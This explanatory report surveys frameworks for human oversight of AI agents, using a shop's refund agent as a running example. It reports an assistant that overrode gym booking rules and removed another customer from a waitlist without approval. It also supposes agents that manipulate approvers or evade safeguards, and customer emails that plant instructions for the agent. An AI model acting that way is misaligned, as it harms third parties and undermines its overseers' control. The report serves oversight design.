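# Levels of human oversight for AI agents: when to direct, supervise or delegate

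## What it means to direct, supervise or delegate to an agent

An AI *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act on a person's behalf, such as by running code, sending messages or changing records. Human oversight means monitoring, checking, interrupting and overruling the agent. A person who *directs* an agent chooses each step and has the agent carry it out. A person who *supervises* lets the agent choose the steps, but either approves them or watches and can step in. A person who *delegates* sets the goal and the limits, lets the agent work alone, and checks the result. Oversight is needed to catch serious mistakes, but too much of it uses up the time the agent should have saved.

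### From answering to acting

Most agents run on large language models, the same kind of model that powers chatbots, but engineers build different software around the model. A simple chatbot returns one piece of text for each question, and a person decides what to do with it. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives an agent three parts: a model that makes decisions, tools that reach other systems, and instructions. Software runs them in a loop, in which the model chooses a step, calls a tool and uses the result to choose the next step. The loop ends when it reaches an exit condition, such as a finished answer, an error or a maximum number of turns.

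Tools change the consequences of an AI system's mistakes. An article in the technology news outlet ITWeb observes that someone can still intervene after a wrong recommendation, whereas a wrong action may already have altered a customer's account. Zhu and Cai (2026) likewise write in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* that a language model becomes a consequential agent when the systems around it let its outputs change something outside it. They also warn against confusing authority to act with skill, since a strong model may have no authority and a weak one may hold broad credentials. An agent's *level of autonomy* is therefore how far its designers let it act without a person's involvement, as distinct from how capable it is. Researchers have built scales of autonomy, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats it as a deliberate design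 decision.

### One refund, three arrangements

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $60 jacket arrived with a broken zip and asks for a refund. Someone has to find the order, check the delivery date against the returns policy, confirm that the jacket has come back, refund the customer and close the case.

An employee who directs the agent gives it one instruction at a time: find the order, show the delivery date, refund $60 to the original card. The employee chooses each step after seeing the outcome of the last, and can stop the work by not giving another instruction. A directed agent can still have powerful tools. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, use the word "supertool" for an agent that can update a database or send a formal notice, but only when a human operator triggers the step.

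Under supervision, the employee hands over the complaint and the agent works out the steps. The employee sees only the steps shown on the screen and can supervise in one of two ways. *In the loop* means that a person must act before the agent proceeds. For example, the agent prepares the $60 refund but can't issue it until the employee clicks to approve it. The request for that click is an *approval prompt*, which asks a person to allow one specific action before the agent takes it. In OpenAI's software for building agents, a developer can require approval for a single tool, such as one that cancels orders. The model can still choose to cancel an order, but the run pauses until someone approves or rejects the cancellation. *On the loop* means that a person watches and may intervene. The agent issues refunds without waiting for approval, while the employee follows a live list and can pause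 the agent.

Many writers use "human in the loop" more loosely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply it to any arrangement in which people actively take part in operating a system, even by labelling data. In the refund example, this looser sense obscures whether money can leave before a person has acted, which is the important point. Having a person in the loop also doesn't guarantee careful review. *Automation complacency* is the decline in a person's attention when a system they monitor rarely fails. For example, an employee who has approved two hundred correct refunds may barely glance at the next.

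To delegate, the shop sets a goal and limits: refund faulty goods up to $100, within 30 days of delivery, once the carrier has scanned the return. The agent chooses the steps and nobody sees them as they happen, so only the limits and the agent's own halts protect the shop while the agent works. In the evening, an employee compares the day's refunds with the order and payment records. The employee can suspend the agent and try to recover money, but by then the agent has already paid any bad refunds from that morning.

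*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that delegation moves the work of checking to other times. Before the run, someone has to decide what the agent may do and which actions need confirmation. During the run, the system has to keep enough evidence for a person to notice a problem. Afterwards, someone has to validate the result and repair any damage. The paper also identifies two weaknesses in that final check. A summary can hide where the decisive action occurred, and the agent that took an action, such as paying a refund, may also write the explanation that justifies it.

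A job title is a poor guide to whether a shop directs, supervises or delegates to an agent. *Relabelling* means renaming a supervisor or process without changing the permissions, information, time or power to stop the agent. If the refund clerks become "agent managers" but keep answering the same prompts at the same pace, they are still supervising.

### What the shop settles before it delegates

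Every delegated action needs an *owner*, a named person who answers for it and has the power to limit, stop or reverse it. For refunds, this could be the head of customer service. Without an owner, the engineers may assume that the business approved the agent's behaviour, while the business assumes that the technology blocks anything improper. ITWeb suggests rehearsing a failure before launch. In a rehearsal of a disputed refund, for example, the team would establish who investigates, who authorises the remedy and who can suspend the agent.

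The agent's *scope of authority* is what it may read, change, send, spend or delete, as enforced by the systems it uses. In the shop, the agent may refund up to $100 and the payment system rejects anything larger. The payment system has to enforce the limit because a written instruction to the agent offers little protection if the system will accept a larger refund.

The payment company Stripe sells such controls. Stripe's *API keys* explains that a business can limit a credential to selected permissions and tag it as belonging to an autonomous agent. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, by default a designated reviewer must approve a refund requested with an agent-tagged credential, and nobody can approve their own request. Administrators can make approval depend on the amount or on the number of requests within a set period. Limiting the number is useful because many small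 refunds, each within the rules, can add up to a serious loss. Administrators can also delete the default rules, so an owner should know who can do so. The shop can require approval for changes to the rules.

A *stop condition* is a circumstance, set in advance, in which the agent must halt or return the decision to a person. It may involve a sum of money, missing information, a broken connection or repeated failure. For instance, if a refund request times out, the agent must halt until it knows whether the first payment went through, because an automatic retry could pay the customer twice. However, AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, warns that agents awaiting approval can stall indefinitely if the queue has no time limit or fallback. Stripe's approval requests expire after 14 days.

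The safe way to hand over work is a *verified handoff*, in which the receiver checks the state of the work and the evidence before accepting it. For example, an employee taking over a disputed refund first looks up the payment record and the carrier's scan instead of relying on the agent's account of them. Ordinary handoffs in agent software involve less checking. In the design OpenAI describes for handoffs between agents, the receiving agent gets the latest state of the conversation and starts work immediately. If the first agent has wrongly recorded the jacket as returned, the receiving agent starts with that error.

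Finally, a *reversible action* is one whose effects people can undo within a known time and with acceptable effort and expense. An employee can delete a draft refund, but a paid refund is mostly irreversible. According to Stripe's *Canceling a refund*, businesses have only a "very short window" to cancel a refund from Stripe's control panel, after which they must create a new charge to get the money back. Requiring approval for a refund does not make it easier to undo. Safin and Balta explain that whether a person must authorise an action depends on how much autonomy the designers allow, while reversibility is a property of the action itself. They therefore put payments and final submissions at a higher level than drafts and pending records, although all of these change records in outside systems.

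### Choosing for each kind of action

The shop can oversee different actions in different ways. The same agent may read order records freely, draft replies for an employee to review, and have no power to make payments. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends this approach for agents that operate a computer as a person would. Designers should explicitly assign a form of oversight to money transfers, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders, and the form can differ between them. For low-risk navigation, a log and a later check may be enough. AWS sorts actions into three tiers. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk actions go ahead with a notice to the operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval.

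A person should decide which of an agent's actions need approval. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, assigns this decision to designers or operators. The agencies also want agents to stop and call a person when they are uncertain. The two recommendations are compatible if the agent's judgement can only add oversight. Safin and Balta distinguish a checkpoint, a pause at a set step whatever the agent has produced, from an escalation, which the agent starts when it judges that it should not go on alone. An agent that is confidently wrong about the returns policy will not escalate, but a checkpoint before payment still gives a person a chance to catch the error.

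Sorting actions one by one can miss harm that comes from combining them. Zhu and Cai note that a series of individually permitted operations can produce a result that no one would permit. In a refund case, reading a customer's address and sending an email are each fairly harmless, but an agent free to do both can send the address to a stranger. The shop therefore has to consider what its permissions allow in combination.

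### Features of the task

How much oversight a task needs depends on how much harm an error could do, whether people can undo the action, how clearly they specify the task, how easily they can check the result, and how much time they have to react. Potential harm is the most obvious factor, since a mistaken $60 refund is a nuisance but a $6,000 one may be a crisis. Advice differs on how much weight to give an agent's good record when errors could be harmful. OpenAI recommends human oversight of high-risk actions until confidence in the agent grows, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) would likewise relax approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners are stricter, advising organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their caution has a sound basis where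 losses are large, because a good record makes errors less likely but doesn't reduce the harm each one does.

Checking an agent's action afterwards helps only if the action can be reversed. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that later review is insufficient for irreversible actions, such as payments or emails to third parties, when they would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Those actions need controls when the agent takes them, such as a confirmation prompt. An ordinary refund rarely carries a risk that serious, but the same practical reasoning applies to money.

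An action that an agent cannot undo may hurt someone who never chose to use the agent. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes for its user. Without the user's approval, the assistant made changes in the booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules permitted. It also removed another customer from a waiting list, which the user had not approved and the assistant could not undo.

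The gym case also depends on how clearly the person specifies the task. Someone who asks an agent to get them into a class hasn't specified which means are acceptable. Similarly, an instruction to "resolve customer complaints quickly" leaves the refund agent to choose between explaining the policy, offering a replacement and paying a refund. If speed is the only stated aim, refunding everyone is an efficient way to meet it. A precise rule about dates, amounts and returned goods leaves less to interpretation, which makes the task better suited to delegation.

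How easily someone can check the result matters too. An employee can compare a refund's amount with the order in seconds, but may have no way of telling whether the customer broke the zip. A longer record of the agent's work does not necessarily help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies on how people verify the work of an agent that uses a computer. In one, participants using a new interface for finding errors in question-answering tasks reported more confidence in their decisions, but their final accuracy did not meaningfully improve. This is a reason not to treat a reviewer's confidence as evidence that a check works. Receipts and database entries from systems outside the agent are more reliable evidence, at least for the facts they record.

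The last feature is the time a person has to react. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents produce intermediate steps faster than people can meaningfully review them, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) doubts that emergency switches and rollbacks will always work against systems that operate so fast and at such scale. If a refund takes two seconds, an employee on the loop can stop only the next one. If the shop instead held each refund in a queue for an hour before releasing the money, the same employee could use the same pause button to prevent a bad payment.

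Applying every control to every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent. *When Agents Act Unwatched* recommends concentrating attention before consequential changes that are hard to reverse, where uncertainty is high, and where an action affects people other than the one who delegated it. Two practical questions remain: how much oversight a particular action needs, and what must be in place before anyone delegates it. Frameworks, experiments, accidents and laws are all relevant to both.

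## Five levels of agent autonomy, defined by the user's role

One way to decide how much oversight an agent needs is to decide what the user will do while it works. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington used this approach to build a five-level scale, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. The user is an operator at level 1, a collaborator at level 2, a consultant at level 3, an approver at level 4 and an observer at level 5. The agent's autonomy rises as the user's involvement shrinks. Other frameworks have adopted the scale, including *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which sorts a company's in-house agents by risk and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels.

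### One research task at five levels

Feng and colleagues use the same example for all five levels, with the same agent and the same request. The agent can operate a computer through the screen, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the user's computer. The user wants help working out how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

| User's role | Who plans | Who acts | Control the user must have |
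|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | User | User, with help from the agent on request | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Both, often in parallel | Either can pass work to the other, and both can see progress |
| 3. Consultant | Agent, with the user's comments | Agent | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no |
| 4. Approver | Agent | Agent | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
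| 5. Observer | Agent | Agent | An emergency off-switch |

At level 1, the user is an operator who directs the agent. For example, the user might decide to read published reports first and look for data later. The agent suggests search terms when the user opens a search engine, and offers to complete lines of code when the user starts to chart the data. This arrangement suits high-stakes expert work and people who want to build their own skills. But an agent can make the user's decisions while trying to help. If it picks which reports to summarise, it has judged which sources are worth reading, and at level 1 that judgement belongs to the user. The agent therefore has to recognise when a choice depends on the user's preferences, a problem Feng and colleagues leave open.

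When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it. The user gives the agent the reports to read and does the data analysis. They work at the same time and add their findings to a shared document. When the agent can't get past a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip the article. The user can rewrite anything the agent has written, or take over if it starts inventing references. Problems are most likely when the user and the agent hand work to each other. Users need to learn what the agent does well before they can divide the work sensibly, and the agent has to cope when the user takes over a half-finished step.

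A user in the consultant role may not be able to take over from the agent. The agent writes the plan, and a user who wants to see the research questions before any statistics has to ask for the change and wait for a new version. As it works, the agent asks which topics to explore further and whether its references are reliable. The user can comment, pause the agent or have it repeat a step. This is supervision, but its quality depends on the agent asking good questions at the right time. If the agent asks too late, the user's correction may undo much of the finished work.

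An approver sees the plan, but the agent doesn't wait for comments on it. Before the work starts, the user lists the actions that need approval, such as logging in to a website. The agent then chooses and analyses the data by itself, and comes back only when it needs an approval or a password, or has a problem it can't solve. In an example from Feng and colleagues about the format of the final report, a level 3 agent, whose user is a consultant, might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas an agent with an approver chooses a short bulleted document and asks the user to approve it. In the terms used so far, an approver supervises the listed actions and delegates the rest.

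That arrangement works well for tasks with many small, low-stakes decisions, but it can fail if the user approves requests without reading them, or if the agent doesn't recognise that an action is consequential and so never asks. Feng and colleagues also raise the possibility that a misaligned agent, one whose aims conflict with the user's, could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Experiments are needed to measure how many bad actions approvers catch in practice.

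An observer receives the finished report. The agent has chosen the sources, changed its own plan and found ways around every obstacle. The observer can read a log of the agent's activity, but their only control is a switch that shuts everything down. Small errors can therefore build up. If the agent misreads a column of employment figures early on, the mistake may pass into the analysis, the charts and the conclusions. The off-switch helps only if someone reading the log notices the mistake in time, and it doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done.

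Feng and colleagues also placed real products on the scale, as they stood in June 2025. Their examples include Microsoft Copilot at level 1, Google's Gemini Deep Research at level 3 and the coding agent Devin at level 4. OpenAI's Operator is at level 2 despite its name, because "operator" in this scale describes the user. Level 5 contains two research systems: Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which tries to carry out whole research projects.

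### Autonomy as a design decision

The example agent is identical at all five levels, so the levels can't measure how good it is. Feng and colleagues therefore treat autonomy as a design decision. Developers can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple, narrow task. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from *agency*, which depends partly on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency.

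A better model therefore doesn't oblige anyone to reduce oversight. The online shop can upgrade the model behind its refund agent and keep the approval prompt. Capability still limits which levels are sensible, since an agent that regularly misreads the returns policy shouldn't handle refunds unsupervised.

If developers decide how autonomous an agent is, other people need a way to find out what they decided. Feng and colleagues propose an *autonomy certificate*, a digital document stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. A government body, a nonprofit or a company would issue it. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent stays at or below a given level. The issuer would run its own private tests before granting the certificate. Each certificate would cover one set of technical specifications and one environment,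 so the developer would have to renew it after giving the agent a new database tool.

Certificates could help people who combine agents from different developers. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only level 5 agents might communicate so little that people would struggle to steer or audit it. Feng and colleagues also think certificates could improve risk assessment. Under some AI companies' safety policies, an agent counts as more dangerous once it can complete certain tasks alone, such as earning its own revenue. But if another agent can do the same after one click from a user, the two carry similar risks. A low level on a certificate is therefore weak evidence of safety when the user can easily do their part without thinking.

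Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level with an *assisted evaluation*, which looks for the least user involvement the agent needs to succeed. The tester chooses a pass mark, *T*, such as completing 90% of a set of tasks. The agent then attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches *T*, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, it tries again with a standby user who gives the approvals and rejections typical of level 4. The user does more in each round until the agent reaches *T*, and the help it needed in that round determines its level. It can take five rounds to place an agent at level 1, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and working up or down.

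The assisted evaluation doesn't quite match the definition of autonomy it is meant to apply. It measures how much help an agent needs, which depends heavily on capability, while a certificate is supposed to limit how far the agent acts without help. Suppose a developer designs a refund agent to wait for approval before every payment, but the agent would choose correctly without help. The evaluation puts it at level 5, although its design gives it much less autonomy. Conversely, an agent that needs constant help in the test may run unattended once a company deploys it. An issuer would need to test both how much help an agent needs and how far it acts without help, and the second test would have to check that the agent stops and waits when its design requires it to.

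### Older scales and the limits of a single number

Engineers were ranking degrees of automation long before AI agents existed. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and nobody could yet build a robot to do unfamiliar underwater jobs alone. The practical answer was to have the computer do short parts of the work. In one system from the same period at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an operator could store the movements for taking a nut off a bolt, run them with one button, and stop the arm or take back control at any moment.

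Sheridan and Verplank's scale has ten levels, given here in the version that later researchers usually reprint. At level 1 the person does everything. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a short list, then a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the person vetoes it within a set time. At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports to the person afterward, at level 8 it reports only if asked, and at level 9 it decides whether to report. At level 10 it acts and ignores the person.

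The older ten-level scale covers some choices that the five roles leave out. For example, the one-hour hold on refunds, during which an employee can cancel a payment, is level 6. None of the five roles fits this, because an approver has to say yes and an observer can only shut the whole agent down. But the ten levels describe one decision at a time, and give little guidance on how a person and an agent should share a task that lasts all day.

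Both scales give a single number to work that has several parts. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens separated four functions that a system can automate: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level. In the refund case, the agent might collect the order and delivery records, compare them with the returns policy and recommend a refund on its own, but leave the payment to an employee. Calling this "medium autonomy" would hide the fact that the agent can't move money. Parasuraman and his colleagues recommended choosing the levels by first considering the effects on the people involved: their workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill. The next considerations are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong action.

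Air traffic control shows why the separation is useful. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended high automation for gathering and presenting information. It recommended high automation for decisions only where uncertainty and risk were low. For other decisions, it recommended that the computer at most suggest a preferred option.

The panel worried most about recovery from failure. Controllers who seldom do a job by hand become slower at it, and they know less about the situation when they have to step in. Automation also allows more aircraft into the same airspace, which makes the situation harder to follow. Safety depends on how far the time available exceeds the time the controller needs to respond. The National Research Council therefore wanted systems whose recovery doesn't rely on skills that are likely to fade. The same concern applies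 to any agent that relies on a person to take over when it fails. For example, after a year of automatic refunds, employees may no longer know how to handle a difficult one.

These models are more useful for identifying design questions than for predicting what people will do. In reply to a critique by Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of types and levels of automation may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They called for research to move from artificial laboratory tasks to the problems that designers of real systems face.

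Data from coding agents also supports separating planning from acting. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* (2026), an essay for software engineers, cites an analysis of about 400,000 sessions with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made roughly 70% of the planning decisions, while the agent did roughly 80% of the execution. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the planning looks like level 1 or 2 and the execution like level 3 or above.

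The essay separates how far one agent goes by itself from how many agents are running and who coordinates them. A consultant to one agent may answer a few questions an hour. With twenty such agents, the same person has a queue of questions and less time to think about each, even though no agent's level has changed.

### How much involvement workers and experts want

Feng and colleagues describe the choices open to developers, but not which ones would suit people at work. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers and AI experts about this. Their Human Agency Scale rates tasks instead of agents, and higher numbers mean more human involvement, the reverse of Feng's levels. At H1 the agent handles the task alone. At H2 it needs a little human input to perform at its best. At H3 the human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either could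 alone. At H4 the agent can't complete the task without human input, and at H5 it can't function without continuous human involvement.

The researchers took their tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, and kept those that people do on a computer at least once a month. Between January and May 2025, they surveyed workers, who rated only tasks from their own occupation that they said they knew. The workers first talked about their jobs in a short recorded interview, then considered factors such as how much expertise and personal contact each task involved. The final data covers 1,500 workers, 844 tasks and 104 occupations. A group of 52 AI experts also rated what the technology could do on the same tasks, with at least two experts rating each task.

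Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of the tasks. Workers wanted more human involvement than the experts considered necessary on 47.5%, and the experts saw a need for more than workers wanted on the remaining quarter or so. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts placed 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Five of the ten occupations where the two groups differed most were among these 16.

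At the other extreme, editors were the only occupation whose workers mainly chose H5. The experts chose H5 only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. They based their ratings on the AI of early 2025, and experts would probably give much lower ratings today, particularly for mathematics.

The gap between the groups may reflect more than a conflict between what workers want and what technology allows. Shao and colleagues describe the workers' answers as the level they desire, but they asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed" to complete the task effectively. A worker who chose H4 may have wanted to keep control, or may have doubted that an agent could manage. The experts also often disagreed among themselves. Their agreement on the scale was 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that workers may not know what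 current AI can do, and that some may have held back honest answers out of fear for their jobs.

The survey suggests that resistance is likely to be strongest where an agent looks most ready to work alone. Preferences varied widely between tasks, which supports choosing a level for each task rather than for a whole job. Workers were positive about automating 46.1% of the tasks, most commonly because it would free up time for more valuable work.

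### Should anyone build a fully autonomous agent?

The top level is the most contested. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that risks to people grow as users give up control, and that developers should stop short of full autonomy. The paper's own scale ranks agents by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the bottom, the model's output does not affect what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, then picks tools, then decides which steps to take and when to stop. A fully autonomous agent can also write and run new code "beyond predefined constraints".

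Their case is strongest for that last step, where the agent writes its own code. At lower levels, developers decide what code the agent can run, so they can block whole kinds of harm, for instance by preventing the agent from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes its own code may open a security hole that no developer foresaw, or build a process that gets around a safeguard. Errors are also harder to contain, because language models produce false statements that look correct, and an agent that acts on one can carry the mistake through many later steps. Trust makes this worse, because people are more likely to believe a wrong answer from a system that is usually right.

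Mitchell and colleagues accept that autonomy has benefits, including more help for users and faster work, but believe that partly autonomous systems offer a better balance. They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when US computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews went to their stations before people compared different warning systems and found the error. The example is persuasive for irreversible decisions, but less relevant to an agent writing an economics report, where a mistake is embarrassing but correctable. The people also needed independent evidence to catch the error, since someone looking only at the faulty display would have seen an attack.

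The best reply comes from Feng and colleagues, who accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases but describe two exceptions. In some tasks, developers may be able to show that user involvement makes the result worse, for example because the information is too complex for users to follow. In others, the agent works in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where its mistakes can't affect the outside world.

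Removing the user during complex work is safe only if there is another way to check the result, because a user who can't follow the information well enough to help may also be unable to judge the result. Software tests can do this for some code, but there is no equivalent for a disputed refund. The closed environment is a more convincing exception, provided the agent can't get out of it. Mitchell and colleagues' concern about agents that get around safeguards applies to simulations too.

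Part of the dispute comes from the two groups' different definitions. Feng and colleagues' example agent can run code at every level, even when the user is working alongside it. A coding agent that writes a new script and waits for permission to run it may therefore rank near the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale but low on Feng and colleagues' scale. A calculator agent that runs all day and gives its user only an off-switch would be at level 5 for Feng and colleagues, but not fully autonomous for Mitchell and colleagues, because it writes no code. Whether fully autonomous agents exist also depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that none are in operation yet, whereas Feng and colleagues had already named two examples in 2025.

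Once the definitions are separated, the remaining disagreement is mostly about research. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes a middle position. It opposes deploying fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings "at this stage of development". That objection could stop applying as the technology improves, and it leaves room for experiments in closed environments. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control however capable AI becomes. Their position is well founded for agents that can cause irreversible harm to others, but they have not shown that it should extend to every agent in a sealed simulation.

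### A level for each class of action

Companies rarely need to settle the argument about full autonomy, because they can give an agent different levels of autonomy for different actions. Some security specialists now sort actions into five classes and set a level for each. *Read* covers looking things up, and *write* covers changes the agent can undo by itself. *Send* covers communicating with people outside the team, and *spend* covers committing money or other resources. *Delete* covers removing anything that people could recover only from a backup, if at all.

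The levels in this approach are simpler than the five user roles. In manual work, a person does everything. In advisory work, the agent drafts and a person acts. Supervised actions wait for approval, conditional ones go ahead within set limits while a person handles the exceptions, and independent ones go ahead with an audit afterwards. The shop might start its refund agent with these settings:

| Class | Example | Level | Reason |
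|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up the order and delivery date | Independent | Changes nothing, if the agent sees only relevant records |
| Write | Mark a case as waiting for a return | Conditional | The agent can undo it |
| Send | Reply to the customer | Supervised | Nobody can unsend a message |
| Spend | Pay a refund | Supervised | Recovering the money is difficult |
| Delete | Remove a customer's record | Manual | The loss may be permanent |

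The shop can sometimes justify a higher level of autonomy by making the agent's actions easier to undo. If the agent archives old customer records instead of deleting them, an employee can restore one in seconds, so approving each record is less important.

Each grant of autonomy also has an expiry date. Suppose the head of customer service, who owns the refund process, lets the agent pay refunds of up to $100 without approval until the end of March. If she doesn't renew the grant, every refund needs approval again from 1 April. Forgetting to renew therefore leads to more oversight, whereas a permanent grant could outlast the person who made it and the conditions that justified it. An autonomy certificate would lapse when the agent's tools or environment changed. An expiry date also covers slower changes, such as a rise in the number of refunds or the departure of the only employee who checked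 them. The shop needs enough staff to handle approvals when a grant lapses.

Before renewing or extending a grant, the owner should review the agent's record, confirm the limits and have a business reason for continuing. She can also set a trigger for an earlier review, such as employees having to reverse two of the agent's actions in three months. A change of model is another good reason for a review, because the existing record covers the old model's actions. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* warns against treating a high level as a mark of status, because doing so encourages people to give agents more freedom than their checks can support.

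A class is only a rough guide to harm. Reading a delivery date and reading a customer's medical complaint are both "read" actions, so the shop should limit which records the agent can open. Text from outsiders is particularly risky because a customer's email could contain instructions meant to make the agent pay a refund or send out private data. While the agent handles such messages, the shop should require approval for payments and other risky actions or tighten their limits. A class also doesn't show how easily people can check the work. *Agentic Autonomy Levels* compares a rewrite of payment software, backed by strong tests and an easy way to restore the old version, with automated documentation that nobody can check against an authoritative source. The payment software can support more autonomy, even though it sounds more dangerous, because engineers can find a mistake and undo it.

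## Microsoft's four patterns of work with agents

In May 2026, Microsoft published a framework that takes account of how different the job of approving one email is from that of approving a week of an agent's work. *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) describes four patterns, in which the person is an author, an editor, a director or an orchestrator. A longer Microsoft article draws the patterns from the recent history of programming and gives a way to identify which one a team is using, by finding the smallest unit of work that a person has to sign off.

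### From a line to a backlog

The units come from software development. A *pull request* is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared version. A *backlog* is the list of work a team has yet to do.

| Pattern | What the person does | What the agent does | Unit of sign-off | Microsoft's example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes the code | Suggests the next line | A line or function | GitHub Copilot |
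| Editor | Describes the aim, then reviews and edits | Produces a full draft | A feature | Cursor Composer |
| Director | Writes a specification, sets limits and judges the finished product | Plans, writes, tests and corrects | A task or pull request | Claude Code |
| Orchestrator | Designs the system, sets policy and decides where to step in | Several agents work in parallel and flag exceptions | The backlog | GitHub Mission Control, Anthropic Agent Teams |

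The patterns can also describe office work, such as handling the customer with the broken zip. An author writes the reply and asks the AI to improve a sentence. An editor says what the reply should cover, gets a full draft and corrects it before sending. A director hands over the whole case, with a written description of a good outcome, and checks the result. An orchestrator sets up several agents to work through all the returns, with one checking orders while another drafts replies. The orchestrator then deals with the cases they flag.

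Microsoft uses "director" for a person who delegates to an agent. A person who directs an agent in the sense used so far, by choosing each step, is closer to Microsoft's "author".

The units in the table don't always get larger from one pattern to the next. A complete feature often takes several pull requests, so an editor may sign off more code at once than a director does. The clearer difference is who finds the mistakes. An editor reads a draft that may not work, while a director receives work the agent has already tested and corrected.

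### Two measures on one ladder

Feng and colleagues place five user roles on a single scale. Microsoft asks teams to map what the person needs to do, what the agent can do, and the unit of sign-off. The unit is useful because a manager can't tell from the label "approver" whether a clerk signs off one refund or a whole day's refunds.

But the four patterns still form a single progression. In Microsoft's account, the agent's abilities and the person's responsibility changed together at each stage, so a team that knows one can infer the other. No pattern describes a person and an agent both doing a lot of the work on the same task, as Feng and colleagues' collaborator role does.

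A figure in Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) does separate the two. One axis is how deeply the person engages with the work, including how much they go back and forth with the AI and how long they spend reviewing. The other is how much the AI does behind the scenes, such as using tools and reasoning through several steps. Both can be high or low in the same session, which gives four modes:

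- **Asking:** both do little, as when someone looks up a date.
- **Delegation:** the agent does a lot and the person little, as when it turns raw notes into a structured summary.
- **Collaboration:** both do a lot, as when they refine a proposal over several rounds.
- **Exploration:** the person is heavily involved but the agent does little, as when someone tests whether it can handle a new kind of work.

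Microsoft's researchers placed the modes in the figure by judgement, not from data. Even so, the figure shows that an agent can take on more of a task without the person being able to step back from it. A shop employee may let an agent gather every fact about a disputed refund and still spend an hour deciding what is fair. Any single scale misses this because it assumes that the person can step back as the agent does more. *The Agency Continuum* (Tschepe, 2026) uses such a scale for its five modes of sharing decisions.

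### When work is ready for a director

Microsoft says work needs a clear specification, a measurable definition of good, and feedback that doesn't require a person at every step before it moves to the director or orchestrator pattern. Programming met these conditions early because an agent can find its own mistakes by compiling the code and running tests, then try again. Microsoft warns that if a team moves work before the conditions exist, quality problems build up unnoticed in everything the agent produces.

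A bug fix at the security company Abnormal is an example of work that meets the conditions. According to Abnormal's *How we turn raw Customer Bug Reports into merged PRs*, a customer's searches on their security dashboard kept returning no results. A support engineer reported the bug at 8:48 one morning. By 9:02 Nora, the company's system of agents, had investigated and recommended the smallest of three possible fixes. At 12:29 it posted a plan that named the two files to change, the tests to run and the parts of the program to leave alone. A coding agent then wrote the fix in under eight minutes and added seven tests, all of which passed. One engineer approved the change at 12:40 and another at 13:34, and neither edited the code.

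The plan supplied the specification, a working search was the definition of good, and the tests gave the agent feedback without human involvement. But the agent wrote both the fix and the seven new tests, so if it had misunderstood the bug, the tests could have shared that misunderstanding and still passed. An engineer who repeats the customer's original search gets better evidence, because that check doesn't depend on the agent's interpretation.

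A negotiation letter is much harder to hand over. Suppose the shop wants compensation from the supplier of the faulty jackets, but also wants to keep buying from them. The shop can specify the number of returns, the sum it wants and the contract clause it relies on, but it can't easily specify how firm to sound or how much to concede if the supplier is short of money.

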